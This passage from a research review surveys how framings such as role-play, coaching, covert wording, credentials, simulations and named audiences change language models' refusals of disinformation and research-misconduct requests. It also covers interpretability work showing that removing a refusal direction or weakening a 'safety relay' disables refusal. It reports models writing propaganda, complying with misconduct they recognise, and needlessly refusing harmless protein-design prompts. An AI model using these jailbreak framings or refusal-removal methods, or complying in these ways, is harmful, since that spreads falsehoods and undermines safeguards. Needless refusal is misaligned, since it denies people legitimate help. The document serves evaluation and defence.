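But when Claude could choose the fallacy, it refused only 0.8% of requests, even though the fictional opponent was the same. It most often chose ad hominem, which it almost always refused to write when asked directly. In about three-quarters of these free-choice answers, it added disclaimers substantial enough to undercut the argument.

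Some framings raised a model's refusal rate for one manipulation technique and lowered it for another. When the user stated an intention to manipulate, Claude's refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 89.5% for red herrings but fell from 14.8% to 9.0% for whataboutism. A framing's effect therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed amount to add to a model's plain refusal rate.

Refusal rates varied little across the 80 claims, from 19.3% to 30.3% when averaged over models and prompts. This is compatible with the large differences between subjects in Maple and colleagues' benchmark, because every request in Kanke's test sought the same kind of harm, a misleading argument. Kanke's result suggests that a developer testing for misleading political arguments would learn more from adding framings than topics.

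Kanke's other main finding is that when the models did not refuse under the coaching framing, they named the fallacy right beside the example in 89% to 99% of their answers, depending on the model. Kanke calls this "labeled compliance". The label is the point of the exercise for a student, but someone preparing propaganda could delete it.

Whether a model scores worse or better as a coach thus depends on how the grader treats labels. When asked directly for whataboutism, GPT-5.5 refused 3.5% of the time and gave an argument with no label or disclaimer 67.2% of the time. As a coach, it never refused, but only 1.2% of its answers lacked a label or disclaimer. A grader that fails any fallacy would score it slightly worse as a coach, while one that fails only unlabeled fallacies would score it much better.

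Kanke did not test whether labeled arguments persuade readers less. Two language models graded the answers and agreed on refusals 98.9% of the time, but no human checked their labels. The test also used only single English messages without standing instructions. A weak argument about the World Cup is much less harmful than a network of fake voters, so the results show how sensitive refusals can be, but not how often a model would help with a serious campaign. Later audits of disinformation requests come closer to measuring that.

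### Requests that hide or reveal scientific misconduct

Models can also be less likely to refuse a request when the user says less about what is wrong with it. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested this in *SciIntBench* with 270 scenarios of research misconduct, such as fabricating data or hiding contrary results. They wrote each scenario in four versions, from the most open to the most covert, and added a legitimate version to check for needless refusals. On average, sixteen models refused 79.4% of the most open requests, 55.5% and 45.4% of the intermediate ones, and 28.3% of the most covert. Newer models generally refused more, but a gap between open and covert requests remained.

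The covert versions differ from the open ones in several ways at once, much like Kanke's coaching framing. In a follow-up reported in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tried to change one feature at a time. They selected 50 prompts for each of four changes and asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite them. Claude refused 40 of the 200 requests. Of the remaining 160 rewrites, 116 passed a check that the intended feature had changed and the other important ones had not. Eight models then answered the original and rewritten prompts.

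| Change to the request | Prompts | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether an act is acceptable instead of asking the model to do it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the text would hide or misrepresent | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Replaces the aim of misleading people with improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% |

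The main result, the rise from 52% to 88%, comes from 32 of the 116 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 29.7 to 42.2 points. Eight models answered each prompt, but eight answers to one prompt provide less information than answers to eight different prompts, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers.

This change is also the least like a pure change of framing, because it replaces a request for text, such as a misleading methods section, with a question about whether writing it would be acceptable. A model can answer that question fully by explaining that the section would deceive readers. The graders judged only whether an answer refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, so they presumably counted this explanation as a refusal. The result shows that models usually give no help with misconduct when asked to judge it, but it doesn't show that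 they would withhold the same text 36 points more often.

Stating the hidden facts is a better test because the requested text stays the same. The 16-point increase suggests that models refuse more when the prompt states what a reader would not be told. This matters for ordinary editing tasks. For example, a user might ask for a shorter methods section that no longer mentions synthetic training images, and the shortened section might contain nothing false.

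Stating a personal motive had a smaller effect, about 8 points. The 3-point drop for a more respectable aim could easily be chance, since there were only 13 prompts. The selection may also have affected all four results, because the rewrites Claude refused to produce were perhaps the most blatant.

Failure to recognize misconduct explains only some of the models' compliance. In separate conversations, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the eight models whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct. The models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, but they refused only 33% of them when asked to do the work. Because the conversations were separate, a model may not have made the same judgment while writing. Explaining why models fulfill requests they can recognize as misconduct would require studying their internal workings.

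Simple standing instructions closed much of the gap. Telling models to assess the request before answering raised the refusal rate across all misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, and reminding them of ten principles of research conduct raised it to 86%. Mistaken refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6% with the first instruction and to 4% with the second. The benefit varied widely between models. With the instruction to assess first, refusal of the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

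### Personas and credentials that raise refusals

A role that calls for caution can make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks in JailbreakBench, a public test set, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Personas can also make models follow harmful requests more often and refuse harmless ones more often. *Persistent Personas* (2025) compared models with and without an assigned persona over long conversations and found both effects at the start. As the conversations went on, the models with personas handled harmful requests more like the models without them, but in conversations centered on the persona, they refused harmless requests increasingly often. A test with only harmful requests in single messages would have shown the initial rise in compliance but missed its later decline and the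 needless refusals.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of whether professional credentials, a common pretext, lower refusals. The test used 36 prompts about protein design, a third of them about harmless human proteins and the rest about proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. The researchers ran each prompt five times on five models, with different standing instructions. One set of instructions described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher whose questions were part of approved work.

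Compared with no instructions, this endorsement reduced refusals in only one model, DeepSeek R1, from 15.0% to 4.4%. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing in either case. Refusals rose from 80.6% to 87.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 94.4% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The increase in the Claude models' refusals came entirely from the harmless prompts, because both models already refused every riskier one. Sonnet refused 41.7% of the harmless prompts without instructions and 61.7% with the endorsement. The margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the credential did not help. If the increase is real, mentioning credentials and approved work may have made the harmless requests look sensitive.

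Most of the Claude refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service rather than from the model itself. A story about who the user is may change how a model responds but have no effect on a separate filter. The pretext also appeared in the standing instructions, as if the company providing the service had vouched for the user. A claim made by the user might have a different effect.

Instructing the models to refuse whenever in doubt changed their ranking. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0% to 86.7% and Mistral Large 3's from 0% to 35.6%, while Sonnet's stayed at 80.6%. The figures for models other than Claude are less certain because one of the three graders often labeled long, substantive answers as "no response", so Weidener and colleagues had to exclude that label from the refusal count.

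### What models refused in the VirtualCrime simulation

Fictional framings often rely on the assurance that nothing real will happen. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing what models do when told the opposite. It put eight models in charge of criminal teams in a text-based simulation, with 40 tasks such as theft, kidnapping and starting a prison riot. A model planned each move, and other models decided whether the move worked and how guards or police reacted.

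Every model in these runs was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation. No version of the planning task presented the crimes as real or left out the criminal role. The runs therefore measure what the models do under this framing, but not how much the framing changed their willingness to do the task.

The refusal rates in the study come from an interview after each run. Tang and colleagues showed the model the log of its actions and asked three multiple-choice questions: whether it had produced the listed actions, whether they had been its own idea, and whether the claim about real events was credible. In some versions, they told the model that a user had carried out its plans in the real world, sometimes adding that there were complete records. In some versions, they also told it that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had come up with the plan.

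Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer in 4.5% of the control interviews. It refused in 73.2% of the interviews that included the claim that the events were real, the supposed records and the statement about responsibility. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of the control interviews and in all those with a claim that the events were real. The six models from other developers never refused. These figures count answers in an invalid format as refusals, so some of the refusals may be formatting errors.

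A refusal here meant declining to answer questions about a finished plan, after the model had already supplied the criminal content. Haiku succeeded in 62.2% of its criminal tasks, the second-highest rate of the eight models, and then refused to discuss nearly all of its runs. Its refusals in the interview therefore don't show that it was reluctant to plan the crimes.

The refusals also did not follow how credible the models rated the researchers' claim that the events were real. Both Claude models rated the claim credible in almost no interviews, but Sonnet refused far more often when the researchers made it. DeepSeek-R1 rated it credible in 94.5% of interviews that mentioned records and still answered every time. The wording of the interview evidently affected Sonnet, though apparently not by convincing it that the crimes had happened.

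To learn whether calling a task a simulation makes a model less likely to refuse, researchers would have to give it the same criminal task both as a simulation and as a real operation, and count how often it refuses each version before taking any action.

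## How often do models produce disinformation and fake campaign material in outside tests?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, tested GPT-4 the same month for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked it for text advancing each of 100 well-known false stories, such as the claim that the US government created HIV. GPT-4 produced false claims for all 100, compared with 80 for GPT-3.5 when it was tested on the same stories in January.

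Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's figure covers disallowed content in general, and GPT-4 could have improved overall without improving on false stories. Many of NewsGuard's prompts also asked for a particular voice, such as a conspiracy theorist's or a state broadcaster's, and GPT-4 was better at adopting one. When the testers asked for a warning from a woman who believed that aliens had contacted her, GPT-3.5 replied that a machine learning model can't contact extraterrestrials. That reply avoided producing a false story, but it looks more like a misunderstanding of the task than caution.

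Arvanitis and colleagues counted any answer with false claims as misinformation, even if the chatbot then debunked them. GPT-4 added disclaimers to 23 of its 100 answers. NewsGuard (2023) repeated the test in August with a random sample of 100 false stories. GPT-4 produced 98 of them, and Google's Bard produced 80.

Researchers have since made similar requests to newer models, and most of those models also wrote the falsehoods. But the tests that give a rate for such requests include no commercial model released after early 2025, and the models now on sale are several generations newer. Old open-weight models matter more than old commercial ones, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it. The tests also cover only text. Image, voice and video generators have separate filters, so a text model's refusal rate doesn't show how easily someone could fake a photograph of a candidate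 or clone a candidate's voice.

### False news articles for 150 audiences

In the largest test, reported in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to turn 324 false stories into news articles in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. They first asked for articles with no particular reader in mind, then for versions adapted to 150 invented audiences, each defined by a country, a generation and a political leaning, such as right-wing American baby boomers. The models produced about 1.6 million texts.

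The table shows how often a model wrote the article without any warning or disclaimer. It leaves out garbled and unfinished texts.

| Model | No audience named | Audience named |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
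| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Even the most cautious model wrote more than half of the articles. The true compliance rates are higher, because an article with a disclaimer still supplies the content. But leaving out garbled texts makes the weaker models look more useful to a propagandist than they were. Vicuna garbled 30% of its texts for named audiences, and counting those as failures lowers its rate from 94% to about 66%.

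Gemma, one of the eight models tested, also did the grading. Human annotators labeled a sample of 424 texts and judged 270 of the 345 coherent ones (78%) to be articles without a warning. That is close to the automatic result, so Gemma's grading probably did not distort the overall rate much.

Some requests openly called the article fake news, while others asked for a news story about a false claim without saying it was false. The averages combine both kinds, so they don't show how much more often models refused the open requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 52% is consistent with Anthropic's near-perfect election scores from 2026, which come from much newer models and different requests.

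Leite and colleagues found the most refusals for stories about religion, health and crime, and the fewest warnings or refusals for stories about justice and the economy. Models refused 54.8% of requests that mentioned Volodymyr Zelensky, and the same share of those that mentioned Adolf Hitler or Nazism. The rates are probably identical because the names appeared together in the same few requests, so this is weak evidence that any one name triggers a refusal.

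Leite and colleagues paid $2,919 for nearly 600,000 texts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, about half a cent each. At that price, even a 50% refusal rate would barely slow down someone willing to try another story or another model.

### Why naming an audience can lower refusal

Across all models and languages, naming an audience raised the share of articles without a warning from 78.2% to 82.2%. Gemma's share rose the most, by 10 points. Claude's and Grok's rose by less than a point, and Llama's fell slightly. These changes are small compared with the 51 points that Galisai and colleagues measured for literary and scholarly rewriting. The overall increase is still surprising, because asking a model to adapt a false story for young left-wing Brazilians does not hide the purpose and, if anything, makes it plainer.

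Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same effect in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*. They asked six models for English articles based on six false stories. Some requests named no audience, some named a group such as students or European conservatives, and some also described the group. The models refused less often when a request named a group, and least often when it also described the group.

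Zugecova and colleagues report refusal rates of 5.2%, 4.5% and 3.5% for the three kinds of request. These appear to be shares of all the texts in the study, because they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%. Each kind made up a third of the texts, so the rates within each kind would be roughly 16%, 13.5% and 10.5%.

If so, the difference in the earlier study was about 5 points, not the 1.7 that Leite and colleagues contrast with their own 4-point rise, and the two studies agree better than they seem to. But most of that difference probably came from one model, Gemma 2 27B, which refused 66% of the requests. None of the other five models refused more than 7%, so adding an audience could not have lowered their refusal rates much.

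Neither study establishes the cause. One plausible explanation is that refusal is linked to particular phrases in the training examples, as Xue and colleagues found. Instructions about a reader's age, country and outlook are common in advertising, journalism and teaching, and probably rare in examples of harmful requests. Adding them makes the request look more like ordinary copywriting, even though the false claim stays the same.

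Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that refusals may also have fallen because the requests were longer. Naming an audience lengthens a request, and adding a description lengthens it further. In the larger study, the added text also told the model to be specific and to use regional and cultural references. A model given all these instructions may leave out its usual warning, which would raise the rates in the table even if the model refused just as often.

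A cleaner test would replace the named audience with equally long instructions about something neutral, such as layout and spelling. If refusals fell just as much, the audience would not be the cause. The differences between languages also need explaining. Naming an audience raised the rate by 7.8 points in English but only 0.1 in Hindi.

Whatever the cause, the safeguards were weaker for the more manipulative texts. Using an automatic classifier, Leite and colleagues counted an average of 4.28 persuasion techniques in the successfully tailored articles and 3.01 in the general ones. They did not test the articles on readers, so it is unknown whether the extra techniques made them more convincing.

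The tone of a request may also affect whether a model produces disinformation. *Generating and Analyzing Tweet-Style Disinformation with LLMs* (Shalan, Ernst and Hopfgartner, 2025) cites 2024 work by Vinay and co-authors, who found that emotional manipulation helped to get disinformation out of models such as GPT-4. This is compatible with the audience result, because in both cases the user changes how they ask without giving the falsehood an innocent purpose.

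### When a plain request is enough

Shalan and colleagues, at the University of Koblenz, asked three models to write short, tweet-style posts about 24 false claims on health and politics. They made each request once plainly and once in each of three jailbreak framings. In one framing they asked the model to play a character without scruples, in another they pretended it had special access that let it write without restrictions, and in the last they told it not to refuse. Of the 288 answers, 68.4% were disinformation and 25% were refusals.

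Plain requests worked about as well as role-play, the most effective of the three framings. This doesn't show that role-play has no effect on models in general, because Vicuna supplied the false post about 93% of the time, counting posts with a warning, which left little room for role-play to raise the rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more informative because it wrote disinformation and refused equally often. But each combination of model and framing had only 24 answers, so the margin of error is up to 20 percentage points either way. One researcher labeled all the answers, and nobody checked the labels.

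As a control, Shalan and colleagues also asked the models to support 24 true claims, using the same framings. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 19.8% of these requests, while the other two models refused none. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore probably refused some of the false claims because of the jailbreak wording or the sensitive subject rather than the falsehood. All three models were already dated when the study appeared.

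Framing can matter much more when a model refuses the plain request. In 2025, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney asked a commercial model for disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the same request as a simulation and gave the model the role of a social media marketer, it produced a whole campaign misrepresenting the Labor party's policy on retirement savings, with posts for each platform, a hashtag strategy and suggestions for images.

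This is the closest of these tests to fake campaign material. Tian and Rizoiu say that several popular models behaved similarly, but they name no models and give no rates, so their example shows only that the framing can work. The example also combines a role with a simulation, and either might have been enough alone.

Other tests use only prompts that have already succeeded. For *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025), Hussain, Zhao and Vincent collected 109 prompts on three false health claims, keeping only those that had drawn misinformation from GPT-3.5. They then ran each prompt three times on GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate on GPT-3.5 therefore largely reflects how the prompts were selected, and the rates on the other two models measure how well the prompts transfer. Neither estimates how often these models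 would help someone who asked in their own words.

The selection also limits what readers can learn about framings from the collection. The largest group, 32 of the 109 prompts, used an alternate reality or another perspective, so fictional framings are evidently common among the prompts that worked. Finding out whether they work more often than other framings would also require counting the fictional prompts that failed.

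### The same six stories in another format

In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) reused the six false stories from the 2024 study, this time asking 16 open-weight models to write social media posts in ten languages. Half of the requests were for posts against the falsehood. Three of the models were also tested in the 2024 study, so their refusal rates on the same stories can be compared.

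| Model | English news articles (Zugecova and colleagues) | Social media posts in ten languages (Macko) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 32% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 2% |

Gemma looked far safer than Llama in 2024, but Llama refused more often in the later test. The difference is larger than it appears in the table, because half of the later requests were legitimate. If Llama refused only harmful requests, it refused about 64% of them.

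The two studies differed in format, language, graders and mix of requests, and Macko ran compressed versions of the models, so nobody can attribute the reversal to one cause. It shows that a model's refusal rate for a given set of false stories can differ from one test to another. Someone who chose the safer of these two models based on news articles might have chosen wrongly for social media posts.

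Newer versions refused much less. Llama 3.3 70B refused 1% of the requests and Gemma 3 27B 3%, while the Qwen3 models refused almost none. Even if all these refusals were in the harmful half, the newer models still accepted well over 90% of the requests to support a falsehood. Gemma partly replaced refusals with warnings, adding a disclaimer to 44% of its texts, up from 26% in the older version.

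Macko also found that posts meant to argue against a false story agreed with it about as often as they disagreed, a failure that refusal rates don't measure. Macko suspects that the prompt described the story in wording that favored it, and that this influenced the models' output. Someone trying to counter a rumor could therefore end up with a post that spreads it, even though the request was harmless and the model was right not to refuse.

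### Repeating a falsehood in answer to a question

Chatbots can also mislead people who only want information. Asking a chatbot about a false story tests whether it knows the truth or can find it, while requesting a false article tests whether it refuses to write one. Refusing is the right response to the request for an article, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a story is true.

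*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the US public radio network NPR, describes an experiment that used only questions. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

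On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted partly correct answers as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

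The chatbots also did better than search engines. They left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than a first page of search results offered only false information about it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is a fair point about how often users see such answers. The chatbots' results are still encouraging for someone who does ask about one of these stories. They have little bearing on whether chatbots would help propagandists, because NPR and NewsGuard never asked them to write propaganda.

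NewsGuard's regular audits mix questions with requests for falsehoods. The *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each of ten false claims with a neutral question, a leading question and a prompt from a "malign actor" who wants to generate misinformation. In *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, the malign-actor prompts ask for the claim in a form ready to share, such as a caption or a breaking news story. NewsGuard defends this mix in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that real users include both neutral people and people with an agenda.

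Testing all three types of prompt is useful, but a single combined rate doesn't show how often chatbots comply with malign requests. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. If this figure gives equal weight to each type of prompt, a rate of 28% could mean that the chatbots complied with no malign requests and got 42% of the questions in the other two types wrong. It could also mean that they complied with 84% of the malign requests and answered every question correctly.

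Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' rate of false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among the prompts they did answer, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the apparent increase came from answering more often. These figures alone don't show that chatbots had become more willing to write propaganda.

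In a later audit for NewsGuard, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. Counting only neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to Chinese state media's dominance of the Mandarin web. Better refusal training would do little to narrow that gap.

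The figures for single chatbots are less reliable because each one answered only 20 questions per language. Meta AI gave false answers 2.5 times as often in Mandarin as in English, but the counts were only five and two. Chinese chatbots did worse as a group. Seven of them failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time in a NewsGuard audit published in August, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

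Lin and Blachez also used malign-actor prompts. They published no rate for these, but they describe one case. In English, the chatbot Pi refused to write a post with a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. When given the same prompt in Mandarin, it also didn't write the post, but it repeated the Chinese government's standard line that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A grader checking only for the requested post would have passed both answers.

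Sometimes a chatbot's builder, rather than its user, wants it to give false answers. The magazine Respiratory Therapy describes a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which researchers set up five chatbots, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation, to give false answers to ordinary health questions. Four of the five did so every time, while the one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 40% of its answers. The researchers also examined publicly available chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store and measured a 97% rate of health disinformation. Users of such a chatbot make no harmful request, so a tester has to put the harmful request in the standing instructions and then ask an innocent question to find this weakness.

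## Why does a role-play or a story weaken refusal?

A commercial model refused to write political disinformation but then wrote it as part of a simulation. Tian and Rizoiu concluded that such models aren't truly aware of what is harmful and have only learned to begin certain answers with a refusal. The tests on scientific misconduct suggest otherwise, because models often failed to refuse requests that they could identify as misconduct.

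The results of experiments on the internal workings of open-weight models mostly match those of the misconduct tests. During role-play, a model usually still distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, but the distinction has much less influence on its answer.

### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model fails to recognize the harm | Inside the model, harmful and harmless requests become hard to tell apart once the framing surrounds them |
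| The model recognizes the harm but does not turn this into a refusal | The difference survives where the model reads the request and fades where it begins its answer; restoring it there brings refusals back |
| The model stays in character | The assigned persona matters most, and pulling the model back to its usual character reduces harmful answers |
| The model judges that the fiction makes the request acceptable | The model rates the request as less harmful in context, and a framing that offers a good excuse works better than one that offers none |

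"Recognize" here means only that the model's internal state differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests. More than one explanation can apply to the same answer, and a poem may weaken refusal in a different way than a role does.

### How ideas about refusal changed

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. This could explain why a model stays in character instead of refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because a model can handle many kinds of text that its safety training never covered, so it may miss the harm in a request written in an unfamiliar style.

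*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A framing that dictates a different opening can therefore avoid much of the training's effect. Tian and Rizoiu estimate that the affected opening is three to seven words long and blame the training examples, which rarely show a model stopping after it has begun to comply.

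Later work confirmed this for standard training but found that it isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that researchers can read a model's assessment of harm even deep into an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examining the model's internal state there. So even a model that has stopped refusing can retain information about the harm.

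As a model processes text, its internal state holds a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a "direction" that they can remove from the model's state or add to it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one such direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

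Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different categories, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and co-authors, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues made a more important correction for role-play. They found that models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, the states grouped requests by whether the model was going to refuse.

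To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction made it answer that a harmless request was harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left its answer unchanged. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the components that carry refusal and found that even greatly amplifying the harm signal produced no refusals.

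### How the safety relay study worked

Chowdhury, Chang and Li applied this distinction to role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They use the term "safety relay" for the proposed link between recognizing harm and refusing. Their main experiments used the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and presented each one plainly and inside four role-play wrappers. Each wrapper gave the model a different professional task: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical case analysis. None was simply a story, so the results are better evidence about roles and professional pretexts than about fiction.

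The harmless counterparts make it possible to separate the harm signal from the effect of the wrapper itself. At each point in the prompt, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests. If r is that difference for plain requests and d is the difference for wrapped ones, their score is

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction. The researchers measured the score over the words of the request and again at the marker that opens the model's turn.

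They then took the requests that a model had refused when asked plainly and split them into those it still refused with the wrapper and those it no longer refused. If a weak signal at the start of the answer matters, the signal should be weaker for the requests the model no longer refused.

Averaged over the wrappers, refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to between 0% and 10.4%. These are the scores in the later layers of the models for one benchmark:

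| Model | At the request, refusal reversed | At the start of the answer, refusal reversed | At the start of the answer, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none retained |

This pattern is consistent with a model that recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, and it is evidence against the idea that role-play completely hides the harm. But the signal also lost at least 70% of its strength in requests that the models still refused, so role-play seems to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing by degrees rather than remove it entirely.

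Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because these models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request cannot change the states already computed for it. The comparison between reversed and retained refusals is more informative because it uses the same position in both groups. The difference between these groups persisted when the researchers used a common reference for both and excluded wrappers with few retained refusals.

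### Restoring and removing refusals

To test whether the weakened signal causes the lost refusals, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the model's state at the start of the answer and left the prompt unchanged. When they added back what the wrapper had removed, Llama refused 100% of the requests it had refused when asked plainly but answered under role-play. This held for all four wrappers. Removing the corresponding signal from plain requests reduced refusals, most of all in Qwen2.5, which stopped refusing 96.8% of those requests.

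These results are best cases, because the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they used to calculate them and reported the strongest settings. The repair's effect also depended on the wrapper. In Qwen3, it raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for military intelligence.

Further tests used fixed settings on 258 request pairs set aside for evaluation, although most had appeared in earlier stages of the project. One edit moved the model's state toward what it would have been without the wrapper's scenario. In prompts with no persona, this edit reduced harmful compliance by amounts ranging from 13.2 points in Qwen3 to 71.7 in Gemma. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so in Gemma it mostly made the model refuse everything. The start of the answer clearly influences refusal, but this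 edit did not restore the model's ability to refuse selectively.

In Llama, the researchers narrowed the effect of the scenario to three attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Replacing the output of these heads with what they produce without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Refusals of harmless requests did not rise, but most answers to those requests were already incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant. This result is therefore poor evidence that a useful model would stay useful after the change.

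The function of these heads is still unclear. The researchers tested whether the heads respond to the difference between acting out an activity and analyzing it, but the heads also responded to wording changes that didn't affect this difference.

The basic pattern also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where one wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering did not remove the vulnerability. These are all open models, and nobody has published the same measurements for the commercial models in the system cards.

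### The persona contributed least

The researchers also divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and the instructions about the task and format. They tested every combination on three models. They kept the provider's system prompt the same throughout, unlike in their first comparison of refusal rates.

| Parts of the wrapper present | Refused | Supplied harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
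| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Task and format instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona had the smallest effect on its own, and the scenario and instructions together raised harmful compliance to 65.8% without it. This suggests that role-play doesn't work mainly by giving the model a character. It looks more like the competing objectives described in 2023, where detailed instructions for a legitimate-looking task conflict with the training to refuse.

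The size of the persona's contribution is uncertain. Language models graded the answers and marked about 16% of their judgments as uncertain, and people did not check a representative sample. In a four-model version of the analysis, if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favorable way, the effects of the scenario and instructions would remain positive, but the persona's effect could disappear or reverse.

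Playing a character weakens refusal more when the character is malicious. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and found a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful-assistant character. They then assigned the models personas chosen because they would plausibly agree to harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona.

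Keeping the model's state within its normal range on this direction reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in two of the models, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Leaving the usual character is therefore one cause of harmful compliance, but not the only one, since a substantial share of the harmful answers remained. Distance from the assistant also isn't harmful in itself. Angel and demon characters are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

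Lu and colleagues also found that models stay close to their usual character when asked to edit text. If so, a loss of character can't explain why models comply with harmful requests presented as ordinary editing.

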